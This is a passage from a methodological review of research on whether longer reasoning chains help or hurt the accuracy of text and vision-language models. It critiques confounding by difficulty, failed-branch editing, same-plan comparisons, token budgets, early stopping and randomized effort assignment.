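where $t_i$ is the number of reasoning tokens (or seconds, for people), $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer, and $\gamma_{\text{item}}$ is a separate constant for each puzzle.

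For the models, a version that separates the two sources of variation gave a slope of −0.23 within puzzles and −1.21 between them. Correct chains were about 21% shorter than wrong ones on the same puzzle, and chains are expected to be about 70% shorter on a puzzle that all the models solved than on one that none solved. Most of the raw gap in length therefore came from differences between puzzles. Among people, by contrast, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones on the same puzzle.

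The within-puzzle slope for the models is hard to interpret because it compares different models on the same puzzle. If a weaker model also tends to write more, the slope can be negative even though length makes no difference for any single model. Wang states this limit. On a second task, which tests reasoning about relations, correct chains were 36% longer when the models were analysed alone, but the slope turned negative when they shared puzzle constants with the human data. Neither result is reliable, because each model made only five to eight errors on this task.

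### Questions that cannot show a difference

A question that a model always or never gets right adds nothing to a within-question comparison, because its answers all have the same result. Such questions can make up most of a test. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, R1-Preview got 5,354 of the 7,500 MATH questions right every time and 722 wrong every time, which leaves 19% with mixed results. If accuracy on those falls by 20 points from the shortest rank to the longest, accuracy on the whole test falls by less than 4 points. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Qwen3-8B answered each question 64 times and had mixed results on 11% of the school mathematics questions.

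Researchers can drop these questions, as *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* does, or keep them. Dropping them gives the association for questions that received both right and wrong answers, while keeping them gives the average over the whole test. Both are reasonable, but researchers should state which they report, since the two results differ here by a factor of five. Which questions get dropped also depends on the number of answers per question. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, all ten of its attempts will be correct about 60% of the time.

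Length may still affect accuracy on these questions even when there is no signal. A model might fail a problem on every attempt of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens but solve it with 20,000. Repeated sampling cannot reveal this if the model never writes that much unprompted. *Thoughtology* similarly warns that its results are not evidence against test-time scaling, the practice of giving models more computation when they answer.

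*To Think or Not to Think* has a further problem, which comes from its measure of length. For each question, it subtracts the mean length of the correct chains only and divides by their standard deviation. This lets the outcome into the measure of length, because correct chains lie closer to their own average than wrong chains do even if length and correctness are unrelated. With $k$ correct chains, the mean squared distance from that average is larger for wrong chains than for correct ones by a factor of

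$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{1 - 1/k} = \frac{k+1}{k-1}$$

With three correct chains, the paper's minimum, the factor is 2, so accuracy would appear to peak at a moderate length purely because of the arithmetic. In the group with success rates of 25% to 75%, each question has at least 17 correct chains out of 64 and the factor is at most 1.125, so the peak there is probably mostly real. Using the mean and standard deviation of all 64 chains would have avoided the problem without any drawback.

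### Chains that are long because something went wrong

Runs on the same question can still differ, and an error in one can make its reasoning chain longer. Two chains may start alike until the model misreads a number in one of them, runs into a contradiction and spends another thousand tokens trying to resolve it.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* offers two explanations for long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. In the first, the model starts down a wrong path and keeps trying until it gives up, so the length is a symptom of the failure. In the second, the model finds the right answer, checks it, wrongly rejects it and gives a different one, so the extra reasoning causes the failure. The paper gives an example of each but does not report how common either is. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* found mostly negative correlations between length and accuracy within questions across ten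 text models, and traces much of the pattern to failed branches in the reasoning.

A within-question comparison can make extra reasoning look harmful when it actually helps. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times. In 70 runs it makes no early mistake, stops after 500 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other 30 it makes one, continues to 1,500 tokens and recovers often enough to be right 40% of the time. If those 30 runs had stopped at 500 tokens, they would have been right only 10% of the time.

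| | Runs | Right answers as written | Right answers if all runs stop at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early mistake | 70 | 63 | 63 |
| Early mistake | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| All runs | 100 | 75 | 66 |

The short chains are right 90% of the time and the long ones 40%, so every method in this section would show accuracy falling with length. Yet the extra thousand tokens produced nine more correct answers. Picking the shortest of several chains would work well here, but cutting every chain at 500 tokens would lower accuracy by nine points. Sampling more answers would only make the estimate of the 50-point gap more precise. To measure the nine-point gain, the researcher has to set how long the model reasons, ideally by assigning lengths at random.

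## Separating the length of a chain from its content

When two chains for the same question differ in length, they almost always differ in content too. Suppose a model usually answers the magnet question in about 60 tokens, but one run takes 120. The model may have used the extra 60 tokens to restate the question or check the poles a second time. It may have started over after misreading a pole. Or it may have followed a different plan and traced the field lines. A length curve would not distinguish between these cases, because the chain is 120 tokens long in each.

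*ARBOR* (2026), a method for locating failures in long chains, distinguishes three kinds of repetition: rederiving a result, working from a hypothesis the model has already rejected, and rechecking a result when nothing it depends on has changed.

Two studies, both using only text, tried to identify what chain length is a proxy for. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* counted the steps that models abandon. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) compared long and short chains that follow the same plan.

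### Counting abandoned steps

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* covers ten reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Qwen3. It uses 16 chains per question on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. Length and accuracy were negatively correlated within questions for most models on both sets. In mathematics, the correlation was clearest on the harder problems, while some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer chains on the easier ones.

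For every model except Claude, the 16 chains span four temperatures, from 0.3 to 1.0. Temperature may affect both length and accuracy, so it could be a confounder even within one question. Comparing only chains sampled at the same temperature would remove this confounder.

To look past length, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a graph with one node per step and mark the steps that belong to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is

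$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}$$

The failed-step fraction is the share of a chain's steps that belong to attempts the model abandoned. If 5 of a chain's 20 steps belong to such attempts, the fraction is 0.25. Using twice as many words for every step would double the chain's length but leave the fraction unchanged. A chain can end in a wrong answer with no failed steps, because the model may not abandon a mistaken attempt.

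A lower failed-step fraction was associated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions. Length and the share of text spent reviewing earlier steps were less consistently associated with accuracy.

The same graphs gave a measure of depth, the smallest number of steps connecting the problem to the answer. In mathematics, greater depth was associated with higher accuracy for nearly all models. Steps that lead to the answer and steps that lead nowhere both lengthen a chain, but they have opposite relationships with accuracy.

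*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026), a later study of a text model, analysed 6,000 chains from Qwen3-8B on 60 competition problems. Correct chains often backtracked early and then moved on, while wrong chains kept backtracking. On the 2024 problems, 4% to 5% of segments in the last twentieth of correct chains showed moderate or stronger backtracking, compared with 21% to 25% for wrong chains. But these figures pool all the problems, so hard problems may account for part of the gap.

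Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, trained a neural network to predict correctness from a chain's structure without seeing its words. On graduate-level science questions, it was right 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the chains, which was 3.4 to 7.8 percentage points better than a predictor based on length alone. A simpler predictor based on counts of steps and links did worse than length, so length is a reasonable stand-in for structure if nobody has analysed the structure in detail.

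### What selecting and editing chains can prove

Two experiments tested whether failed steps cause wrong answers. The first selected, from 64 answers per question, the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 points over choosing at random. Choosing the shortest chain also helped most models, but generally by less.

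They present this as causal evidence. But the rule, like picking the shortest chain, doesn't change any of the chains, so it would work just as well if failed steps were only a symptom of whatever leads to wrong answers.

When the researchers repeated the test on 180 older competition problems, choosing Qwen's shortest chain gave an accuracy of zero, and so did choosing the chain with the least reviewing. The shortest of 64 outputs may have been empty or broken, and such an output would also contain no reviewing text. The researchers suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training, but memorized problems should produce short correct answers.

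The second test is stronger because it changes the chains. The researchers took 80 wrong chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120B. They cut each one off after an abandoned branch and had the model continue eight times from there. They then repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table lists the share of continuations that reached the right answer:

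| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. In three of the four rows, replacing it with the summary produced most of that gain. A brief record of a failed approach therefore seems to do little harm in these cases, while the full text of the attempt makes recovery less likely.

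This is good evidence about chains that went wrong, but the researchers edited only those. In a chain that reached the right answer, an abandoned branch may have ruled out a tempting mistake, and deleting it could lower accuracy. Using only wrong chains also favours deletion, because removing almost any late stretch of text has some chance of removing the error. The study lacked a useful control, which would be to delete an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning from the same chains.

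Deleting text also may not remove the idea for good, since *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often write a deleted idea again later in the chain. The gain of 8 to 14 points is therefore the effect of deleting the text once, which could differ from the effect of keeping the idea out of the chain altogether.

### Long and short answers with the same plan

In their main experiment, Wang and Reid sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same questions, without editing anything. They looked for pairs of answers that followed the same plan, where one had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers in both chains masked. The main test was MATH-500. Claude Opus 4.8 then repeated the judging on 6,065 pairs, including every pair with one right and one wrong answer.

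The table shows how much more accurate the longer answers were, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Models | Qwen as judge | Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.9 (1.0 to 2.7) | +3.2 (2.2 to 4.3) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| Non-reasoning models | +0.4 (−1.6 to 2.3) | −2.4 (−4.6 to −0.2) |

The extra tokens made almost no difference for the independently trained reasoning models, including Qwen3, Magistral and gpt-oss. In Qwen3-4B, however, the raw correlation between length and correctness was −0.252. Wang and Reid conclude that the apparent harm from length disappears once the plan is held fixed.

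That is plausible, but the two numbers aren't on the same scale. The first is a correlation for one model, and the second is an accuracy gap of −0.005 pooled over 13. The paper also does not state whether the correlation compares answers to the same question, so question difficulty may explain part of it. A more direct comparison would use pairs with different plans. If a share $s$ of all long-short pairs follow the same plan, the overall accuracy gap is

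$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = s\,\Delta_{\text{same}} + (1-s)\,\Delta_{\text{different}}$$

Suppose the two answers share a plan and are equally accurate in 60% of pairs, while in the other 40% the plans differ and the longer answer is 20 points less accurate. The overall gap is then −8 points, all of it from pairs with different plans. Reporting $\Delta_{\text{different}}$ for each model would show whether real data look like this.

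#### Exceptions

The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models gained from length on both MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 4.6 points on GSM8K. Models that others built from the same base and teacher showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid attribute it to a quirk of the released weights. On MATH-500, the gain is not statistically significant for two of the five models considered individually.

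Some non-reasoning models also gained on GSM8K, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B and 4.6 for the smallest Qwen3 with thinking turned off. On MATH-500, the result for non-reasoning models changed sign depending on the judge, so it is safest to draw no conclusion from it.

#### What the extra tokens contained

A language model that did not know which answers were correct then labelled the extra text in the longer answers. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer answer won than when it lost. In the DeepSeek models, checks such as putting the result back into the original equation were more common when the longer answer won. The same was true in the independently trained models, even though their longer answers were no more accurate on average.

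This is still a correlation. A model with the right result may simply find it easier to write a check that works out.

The result seems to conflict with *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, where more reviewing went with lower accuracy for most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics, where it was more accurate when it reviewed more. The two results may still be compatible, because that study's "review" label includes rereading, restating and backtracking as well as checking. A stuck model that goes back over its work gets the same label as one that tests a finished answer. The chains in that study could also follow different plans.

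#### Does fixing the plan remove too much?

The second judge largely resolves the reasonable worry about the judging for the reasoning models. The restriction to a single plan is a bigger problem. Suppose a model tries to solve a geometry problem with coordinates, gets stuck, switches to similar triangles and gets it right. A shorter run uses only coordinates and gets it wrong. The judge would find two different plans, so the comparison would exclude this pair. Longer reasoning may help mainly by letting a model change its plan, and the design leaves out that benefit. It also leaves out cases in which a model abandons a good plan.

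The near-zero result therefore applies to extra tokens used within one plan and is not an estimate of the length effect. There could also be a moderate advantage on uncertain questions, because pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong pull the average toward zero.

### The same reasoning in more words

Wang and Reid also rewrote chains to control their content more tightly. In their example, a boy has 6 toys, buys 8 more, gives away 5 and then doubles what is left. The concise version has three equations, and the verbose one explains the same three steps in full sentences. A model then reads the question and one version of the chain and gives the answer. The numbers in the chain are masked so that the model cannot copy them.

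The verbose version typically added 1 to 4 points when a language model judged whether the rewrites were equivalent. On a coin-flip tracking task, however, one Qwen3 model lost 20.6 points and another gained 16.4.

The paper counts a combination of model and test as positive if the result is positive under at least one of two checks for equivalence, and 25 of 32 combinations meet this standard. The standard is lenient because 20 combinations had both checks and so had two chances to come out positive. If verbosity had no effect, between 16 and 21 of the 32 would still be positive by chance, depending on how closely the checks agree. Under the language-model judge alone, 20 combinations are positive.

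Masking the numbers also favours the verbose version, because it reduces the three equations to little more than a list of operations, while the sentences still mention toys that somebody buys and gives away. When Wang and Reid masked every number in the rewrites, the verbose version's advantage roughly tripled. They are probably right to take this as a sign that the wording itself carries useful information. But a model that writes its own chain has access to the numbers, so it depends less on the sentences.

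Wang and Reid tested the effect of token count more directly in a separate experiment on GSM8K. They padded concise chains of about 19 words with fluent but irrelevant text to reach about 119 words. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points across six models. Real reasoning of about 139 words gave higher accuracy than the padded version on all six, by 2 to 25 points. The abstract's claim that filler recovers "none" of the benefit is slightly too strong, given Mistral-7B's 4.9-point gain, but most of the benefit clearly came from the content.

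In all these experiments, the model reads a chain it would not have written, which is a weakness because a model may use supplied text differently from text it produces itself. In a pilot test of 335 verbose rewrites, the model would not have accepted the first token of any rewrite as its own, even when the same model had written the rewrite under a different prompt. The edited chains in the failed-branch experiment have a milder form of this problem because most of their text is the model's own. The same-plan pairs avoid the problem, and they also suggest that extra words alone have little effect.

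### What a multimodal version would have to hold fixed

As of December 2026, no multimodal study appears to pair answers by plan or measure the failed-step fraction. A same-plan study with pictures would also have to match the two chains' descriptions of the picture. For example, the right and wrong magnet chains follow the same plan but differ on which poles face each other, so a judge comparing only the plans would accept them as a pair.

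The failed-step fraction could also miss such errors, because a model that misreads a picture without detecting the mistake would not abandon a step because of it. In Banfi and colleagues' text study, the structure of the chain revealed only about 8% of the steps with hallucinated content. Length may do no better, since Chen and colleagues found no clear correlation between length and accuracy on perception benchmarks.

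Researchers could match chains on what they report by having models describe the picture separately from their reasoning, then pairing long and short answers whose descriptions agree. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) has models write down what they see before they reason about it, and scores the two parts separately. *VRIQ* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, asks models to describe the picture for someone who cannot see it, and a judge model compares each description with a verified one. *VRIQ* cautions that a written description is not the model's internal representation of the picture, and that a model may do some hidden reasoning before it writes one.

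Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, offer a stricter option. They had models describe each image without seeing the question and then answer from the description alone. Across four models, average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points compared with answering from the image. Sampling many chains from one such description would give every chain the same starting information. But the model could not look at the image again, so this design would leave out any benefit of doing so.

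#### Does the model check the picture?

The extra tokens would also need different labels. Jin and colleagues separate visual reflection, such as doubting what an object is, from verbal reflection on the argument. In the reasoning models they tested, verbal reflection peaked in the middle of the chain, while visual reflection declined throughout.

When a model writes that it is checking the image, it may not be doing much checking. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one image, replaced it with a similar image that had a different answer, and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again". The largest Qwen3-VL thinking model scored 88.8% normally and 34.1% after the swap. When a user asked for the check in a new message, it scored 85.4%. The test is somewhat artificial, since images don't normally change halfway through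 an answer, and missing a swap is different from a model missing its own error. Still, a multimodal study should not count every sentence about checking the image as a real check.

*VIG* (2026), a method for shortening multimodal chains, measured how much each token depends on the image. In about 1,700 answers to mathematics questions, the average dependence per token fell as chains got longer (correlation −0.569). The researchers found that the added text was disproportionately restatement, self-checking and generic algebra. Part of the correlation may be dilution, because a fixed amount of text about the picture makes up a smaller share of a longer chain.

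#### The nearest multimodal evidence

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, come closest to showing what the extra steps do. They stopped the chains of five multimodal models after every step and forced an answer, to find chains that reached a right answer but ended in a wrong one. In one case, a model counted six bricks correctly, then wrote that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five. A judge model sorted 4,842 such failures by cause. Visual and logical errors dominated, and calculation errors were never the largest group for any model on any benchmark.

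Some of the early right answers were probably lucky. A model that made a new random guess at each of five points on a four-option question would be right at least once 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that the problem was more common on free-form questions (24% of solved questions) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though guessing rarely works on free-form questions. This is a fair argument, but free-form questions may also have longer chains, which would give the model more chances to reach the right answer along the way.

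Among multimodal studies, *Journey Before Destination* (2025) is the closest to the editing experiment. Its method finds steps that misdescribe the image and has the model rewrite them. For ThinkLite-VL, this made the chains more faithful to the images and the final answers more accurate. Unlike deleting failed branches, rewriting faulty steps can improve a chain without shortening it.

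## Setting the length of reasoning by experiment

In all the comparisons so far, the model set its own reasoning length after seeing the question. A researcher can instead set the length, running the same model on the same questions at two or more lengths. Hard questions and early mistakes then no longer determine which answers come from long chains. However, every method of changing a chain's length also changes something else.

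### Five ways to change the length

| Method | What the researcher does | What changes besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Caps the number of reasoning tokens | Chains that reach the cap end in the middle of a thought |
| Effort setting | Picks one of the provider's levels | Possibly the whole style of reasoning, since training defines what each level means |
| Instruction | Asks for brief or thorough reasoning in the prompt | What the model writes about, such as extra checks |
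| Forced continuation | Prevents the model from finishing and adds a word such as "Wait" | The model gets a hint that its answer was wrong |
| Early stopping | Cuts the chain and demands an answer | The model answers at a point where it had not planned to finish |

A token budget sets a maximum length, so raising it from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens affects only the chains that would have gone past 4,096, and the average length may hardly change. Instructions in the prompt control length even less precisely. In the distractor study described earlier, prompts that set a maximum of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens produced much longer chains than the ordinary prompt did.

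Forced continuation has a built-in bias because the added "Wait" hints at an error whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and the hint makes it change a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones and correct a tenth of its wrong answers. Accuracy falls to 66%. The hint alone could explain this drop, even if the extra tokens did no harm. Repeating the run with a neutral word such as "Next" would help separate the effect of the hint from that of the extra tokens.

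Early stopping has the advantage of leaving the text up to the cut exactly as the model wrote it. But prompting for an answer adds new text. For example, Caldarella and colleagues end each cut chain with "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the start of an answer. Early stopping also measures only what the model can answer at that point in its chain. The model might do better or worse with a small budget from the start, because it could reason differently to fit that budget.

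### Budgets and effort levels in multimodal tests

The clearest gains from a larger budget come from video. *PerceptionComp* (2026) has 1,114 five-option questions about 279 crowded, fast-moving videos, and each question combines several conditions. One question asks the model to find a shop with a glass cube entrance, then two food trucks of the same colour beside it, then the moment when a car of that colour appears, and to name the colour of a passing cyclist's vest. People got 85% of the questions right when they could rewatch the video, but only 19% after a single viewing, which is about the same as guessing.

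The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 of the questions with budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens. Accuracy rose with every increase. If the budget made no difference, four accuracies would still come out in rising order one time in 24, so the steady rise is fairly good evidence by itself. *PerceptionComp* attributes the gain to longer chains, which let the model keep track of what it has already established. This makes sense for questions that depend on a series of findings. Part of the gain could also come from fewer chains being cut off. A customer choosing a budget benefits either way, but avoiding cutoffs has little to do with deeper reasoning.

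More video frames also helped. GPT-o3's accuracy rose from 34.0% with 16 frames to 43.54% with 50. The second score can't come from 500 questions, because that would mean 217.7 right answers, and it matches the model's score on the full test. The two scores therefore probably come from different sets of questions.

In the same paper, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. The paper attributes this to Pro's longer chains, which it says include too much irrelevant detail. This comparison is much weaker evidence about length than the budget experiment, because the gap is 1.5 points, or 17 questions, and the two models differ in many other ways.

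#### Counting colours and counting blocks

More thinking can help with one question about a picture and hurt with another question about the same picture. A set of tests with 3D objects, each built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and shown from two sides, gave Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B four budgets. These are the average accuracies of the two models:

| Task | No thinking | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
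|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the different colours | 49.0% | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Count the blocks | 37.4% | 20.7% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Find the false 2D projection | 51.5% | 49.6% | 45.9% | 45.8% |

Accuracy on colour counting rises by 10.2 points (95% interval 3.4 to 17.3) up to 2,048 tokens and then levels off. Accuracy on block counting falls by 17.6 points between no thinking and the largest budget. Writing helps with colours because a model can list them one at a time and check each against the list. To count the blocks, it has to work out a 3D shape from two views, and it tends not to correct a wrong first impression of that shape. In a hand-checked sample of reasoning traces from these tests, 42 of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer contained a misreading of the picture.

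The large drop in block counting is probably not an effect of length, though. Nearly all of it occurs between no thinking and a budget of 1,024 tokens, and quadrupling the budget after that lowers accuracy by less than a point. The prompts also changed at that first step, from short ones to ones with instructions for breaking the task into parts. Only the last three columns vary the budget alone, and between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens the changes are +1.9, −0.9 and −3.8 points. Longer reasoning therefore does little or no harm to block counting, and somewhat more to projections.

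#### Medical cases with several images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, built a test from published radiology cases. The model reads a short clinical history, looks at about eight images and picks one of five diagnoses. GPT-5.2 answered all 720 test cases at each of five effort levels:

| Effort | Right answers out of 720 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 357 | 49.6% |
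| Low | 381 | 52.9% |
| Medium | 392 | 54.4% |
| High | 384 | 53.3% |
| Extra high | 395 | 54.9% |

(The paper's main text gives 49.9% for no reasoning, but 357 out of 720 is 49.6%.)

The step from none to low is a reasoning effect in the terms used here, and the steps above it are length effects. The first step accounts for 24 of the 38 extra correct answers. If a fifth of the answers change between two settings, the margin of error for the difference is about ±3.3 points. On that assumption, the total gain of 5.3 points is clearly larger than chance variation, but the 1.9-point gain from low to extra high and the dip at high effort are not. GPT-5 mini shows much the same pattern, with 33.1% at minimal effort, 39.0% at low and 39.7% at high. For these models, a little reasoning improves accuracy on this test, but there is no good evidence that more reasoning improves it further.

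Yao and colleagues argue that extra reasoning helps mainly when a model can already read the images reliably. They hid some of the images and compared GPT-5 at minimal and medium effort. With 80% of the images visible, GPT-5 scored 8.1 points higher at medium effort. With no images, it still scored 4.6 points higher, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the images. The model may have been reasoning about the clinical history or ruling out unlikely options.

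Whether a larger budget helps thus depends on the task, as it did for the thinking budgets in *MMR-Life*. The average effect over a mixed test could easily be zero even if accuracy rises on some tasks and falls on others.

### Stopping chains early

Early stopping gives many lengths from one chain, so it can show where in the chain accuracy improves. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* applied it to three multimodal models, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. The researchers cut each chain at commas, full stops or line breaks, asked for an immediate answer, and plotted accuracy from 0% of the chain (a direct answer) to 100%.

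Accuracy rose over the early part of the chain, levelled off and then fell slightly. It fell most on MMStar and HallusionBench, two tests that depend heavily on looking closely at the image. Accuracy on these tests ended more than 2 points below its peak, which nearly cancelled the gain from reasoning.

Every chain stops at the same share of its length, so this curve does not use the right answers to decide where to stop. It also holds the question fixed, since each chain contributes to every point on the curve. A company could not apply the rule directly, because a chain's halfway point is unknown until the chain ends. The drop is small. MMStar has 1,500 questions, and if a tenth of one model's answers differ between the peak and the end, the margin of error is about 1.6 points. Choosing the highest point after seeing the curve also exaggerates the drop a little. The drop is probably real,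 but it does not support the idea that long reasoning badly damages accuracy.

#### Does the model stop using the image?

The researchers propose a cause they call visual forgetting, in which the model relies less and less on the image as its own text grows. They offer several pieces of evidence, which vary widely in strength.

The first is attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token when it writes the next one. In Vision-R1, the share of attention on image tokens fell almost to zero. But the plot shows one randomly chosen example, and some decline is expected anyway. Attention weights always add up to 1, so the image tokens' share tends to shrink as the chain adds more tokens.

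The second is a pair of interventions at four points in the chain, where the researchers either showed the image again or inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both reduced the late slip, and showing the image again raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points. This fits visual forgetting, but the repeated image arrived as a new message from the user. Shi and colleagues found that models check a picture far better when a user's message prompts them to, so the new message might have helped even without the image. Inserting a blank picture in the same way would test this.

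The third test is more direct. The researchers cut reasoning chains from Qwen2.5-VL-7B at various points, inserted a short statement about the picture, and had the model judge whether it was true. The model did reasonably well when the statement came early in the chain, but its score approached 50%, the level expected from guessing, when the statement came late. This shows that the model had trouble using the image late in the chain, regardless of its attention pattern.

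Attention seems to be a poor training target. Rewarding a model for attending to the image raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 51.6% to 51.8%, while rewarding it for judging such statements correctly raised the average to 56.0%. With the second reward, accuracy kept rising to the end of the reasoning chain. Long reasoning therefore doesn't have to cause a late drop in accuracy, at least for models that have learned to keep using the image.

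#### Stopping points chosen with the right answer

In an error analysis separate from the accuracy curve, GPT-5 sorted Vision-R1's wrong answers by cause and attributed 55% of them to perception. The paper counts an error as recoverable if the model would have answered correctly at *any* earlier cut. By this definition, 32.35% of the perception errors were recoverable. Picking that cut requires knowing the right answer, so the figure does not measure how many errors a shorter chain would have prevented. The researchers call it a loose metric.

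The main result of Caldarella and colleagues depends on the same kind of knowledge. They used the answers they forced after each step to calculate how accurate a model would be if it stopped at the first correct one. According to their abstract, this improves accuracy by up to 21%, and in the text they cite a gain of 23.3 points for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of competition problems with diagrams. The average gain was nearly 10 points.

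A rule like this can never lose. Let $Y_i(s)$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly when stopped at point $s$. Stopping every chain at the same point gives at best the left side below, and choosing the point separately for each question with the right answer in hand gives the right side:

$$\max_s \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(s) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_s Y_i(s)$$

Suppose a test has four questions. The model gets questions 1 and 2 right when stopped early, 3 and 4 when stopped midway, and 1 and 3 with the full chain. Accuracy is 50% at every stopping point, so length makes no difference on average. But each question has at least one point where the answer is right, so the informed rule, which can choose that point, scores 100%. Reporting the 50-point difference as a gain from stopping early would mistake fluctuation in the answers for a benefit of shorter reasoning.

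The published results follow this arithmetic. The model MM-Eureka scored 76.4% on VMCBench, a multiple-choice test about images. On another 9.6% of the questions, it reached the right answer and then lost it. The informed rule counts those questions as correct, which raises accuracy to 86.0%, so the gain equals the share of lost answers. Caldarella and colleagues state that their rule needs the right answer and that nobody could deploy it. But their conclusion that good stopping is worth substantially more than additional reasoning goes further than these results allow, because it compares an unreachable ideal with a gain that models already achieve.

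They also tried a rule that anyone could use, which stops when the forced answer has stayed the same for several steps in a row:

| Rule | Accuracy | Mean number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 66.5% | 17.2 |
| Stop after 5 unchanged answers | 64.3% | 8.9 |
| Stop after 2 unchanged answers | 63.2% | 5.1 |

The usable rule lowers accuracy by 2 to 3 points, so the steps removed under these two rules had corrected more answers than they spoiled. The loss might still be acceptable, since the stricter rule removes 70% of the steps, and a better rule might avoid it. The study's other figures for these rules are harder to use. It reports that the share of questions with a lost right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4% under the five-answer rule. Adding accuracy to that share gives the share of questions that had a right answer at any point, which would rise from 76.6% to 82.7%. But a shortened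 chain cannot contain more right answers than the full chain, so the study probably defined the 10.1% and 18.4% shares differently.

### Comparing the lengths that were assigned

Researchers can randomly assign questions to the low or high effort setting, just as they randomly choose which patients get the drug in a medical trial. The two groups will then have about the same mix of hard questions, blurred pictures and anything else that affects accuracy, including things no one has thought to measure.

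Random assignment protects only the comparison between the assigned groups. Once the model starts to write, it again produces longer chains for some questions than for others, and an analyst who sorts the answers by the length they turned out to have brings back the original problem. Here is a made-up experiment with 2,000 questions, half of them easy:

| Assigned effort | Questions | Mean length in tokens | Right answers |
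|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 easy | 300 | 450 (90%) |
| Low | 500 hard | 700 | 170 (34%) |
| High | 500 easy | 500 | 455 (91%) |
| High | 500 hard | 2,500 | 195 (39%) |

The low group averages 500 tokens and 62% accuracy, and the high group averages 1,500 tokens and 65%, so longer reasoning raises accuracy by 3 points. Now suppose the analyst ignores the assigned groups and divides all 2,000 answers into a shorter and a longer half. If lengths stay close to the average for each group and difficulty level, the shorter half contains all the easy questions, at 90.5% accuracy, and the longer half all the hard ones, at 36.5%. Longer reasoning then appears to lower accuracy by 54 points.

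This also happened in the 2026 experiment in *Free Energy Heuristics*, where comparing assigned lengths and comparing realised lengths gave effects with opposite signs.

Medical statisticians call the first comparison an intention-to-treat analysis. They keep patients in their randomly assigned group, even those who never take the drug. Similarly, every answer here should stay in its assigned group, including a high-effort chain of only 200 tokens and a chain that reached the length limit before finishing. Dropping the unfinished chains would bring back the selection problem described earlier, because more of them would come from the high-effort group.

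The comparison becomes more precise if the model answers every question under both settings. In the example, with 1,000 questions in each group, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 4 points either way, so the experiment could not rule out zero difference. If the model answered all 2,000 questions under both settings and a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong, the margin would be about 1.4 points. Running both settings costs twice as much as assigning one, but it is much cheaper than finding the extra questions needed to get the same precision from separate groups. The order of the runs should still be random, in case the provider updates the model during the experiment.

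### From assigned groups to an effect per token

The 3 points are the effect of the effort setting. To get an effect of length, the analyst divides the difference in accuracy by the difference in mean length:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{high}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{low}}}{\bar{L}_{\text{high}} - \bar{L}_{\text{low}}} = \frac{65 - 62}{1{,}500 - 500} = 3 \text{ points per 1,000 tokens}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the accuracy of an assigned group in percent and $\bar{L}$ is its mean length in tokens. Statisticians call the assignment an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes the cause of interest (length) and has no other connection with the outcome (accuracy). The ratio uses only the variation in length that came from the assignment, so the link between length and difficulty does not affect the estimate.

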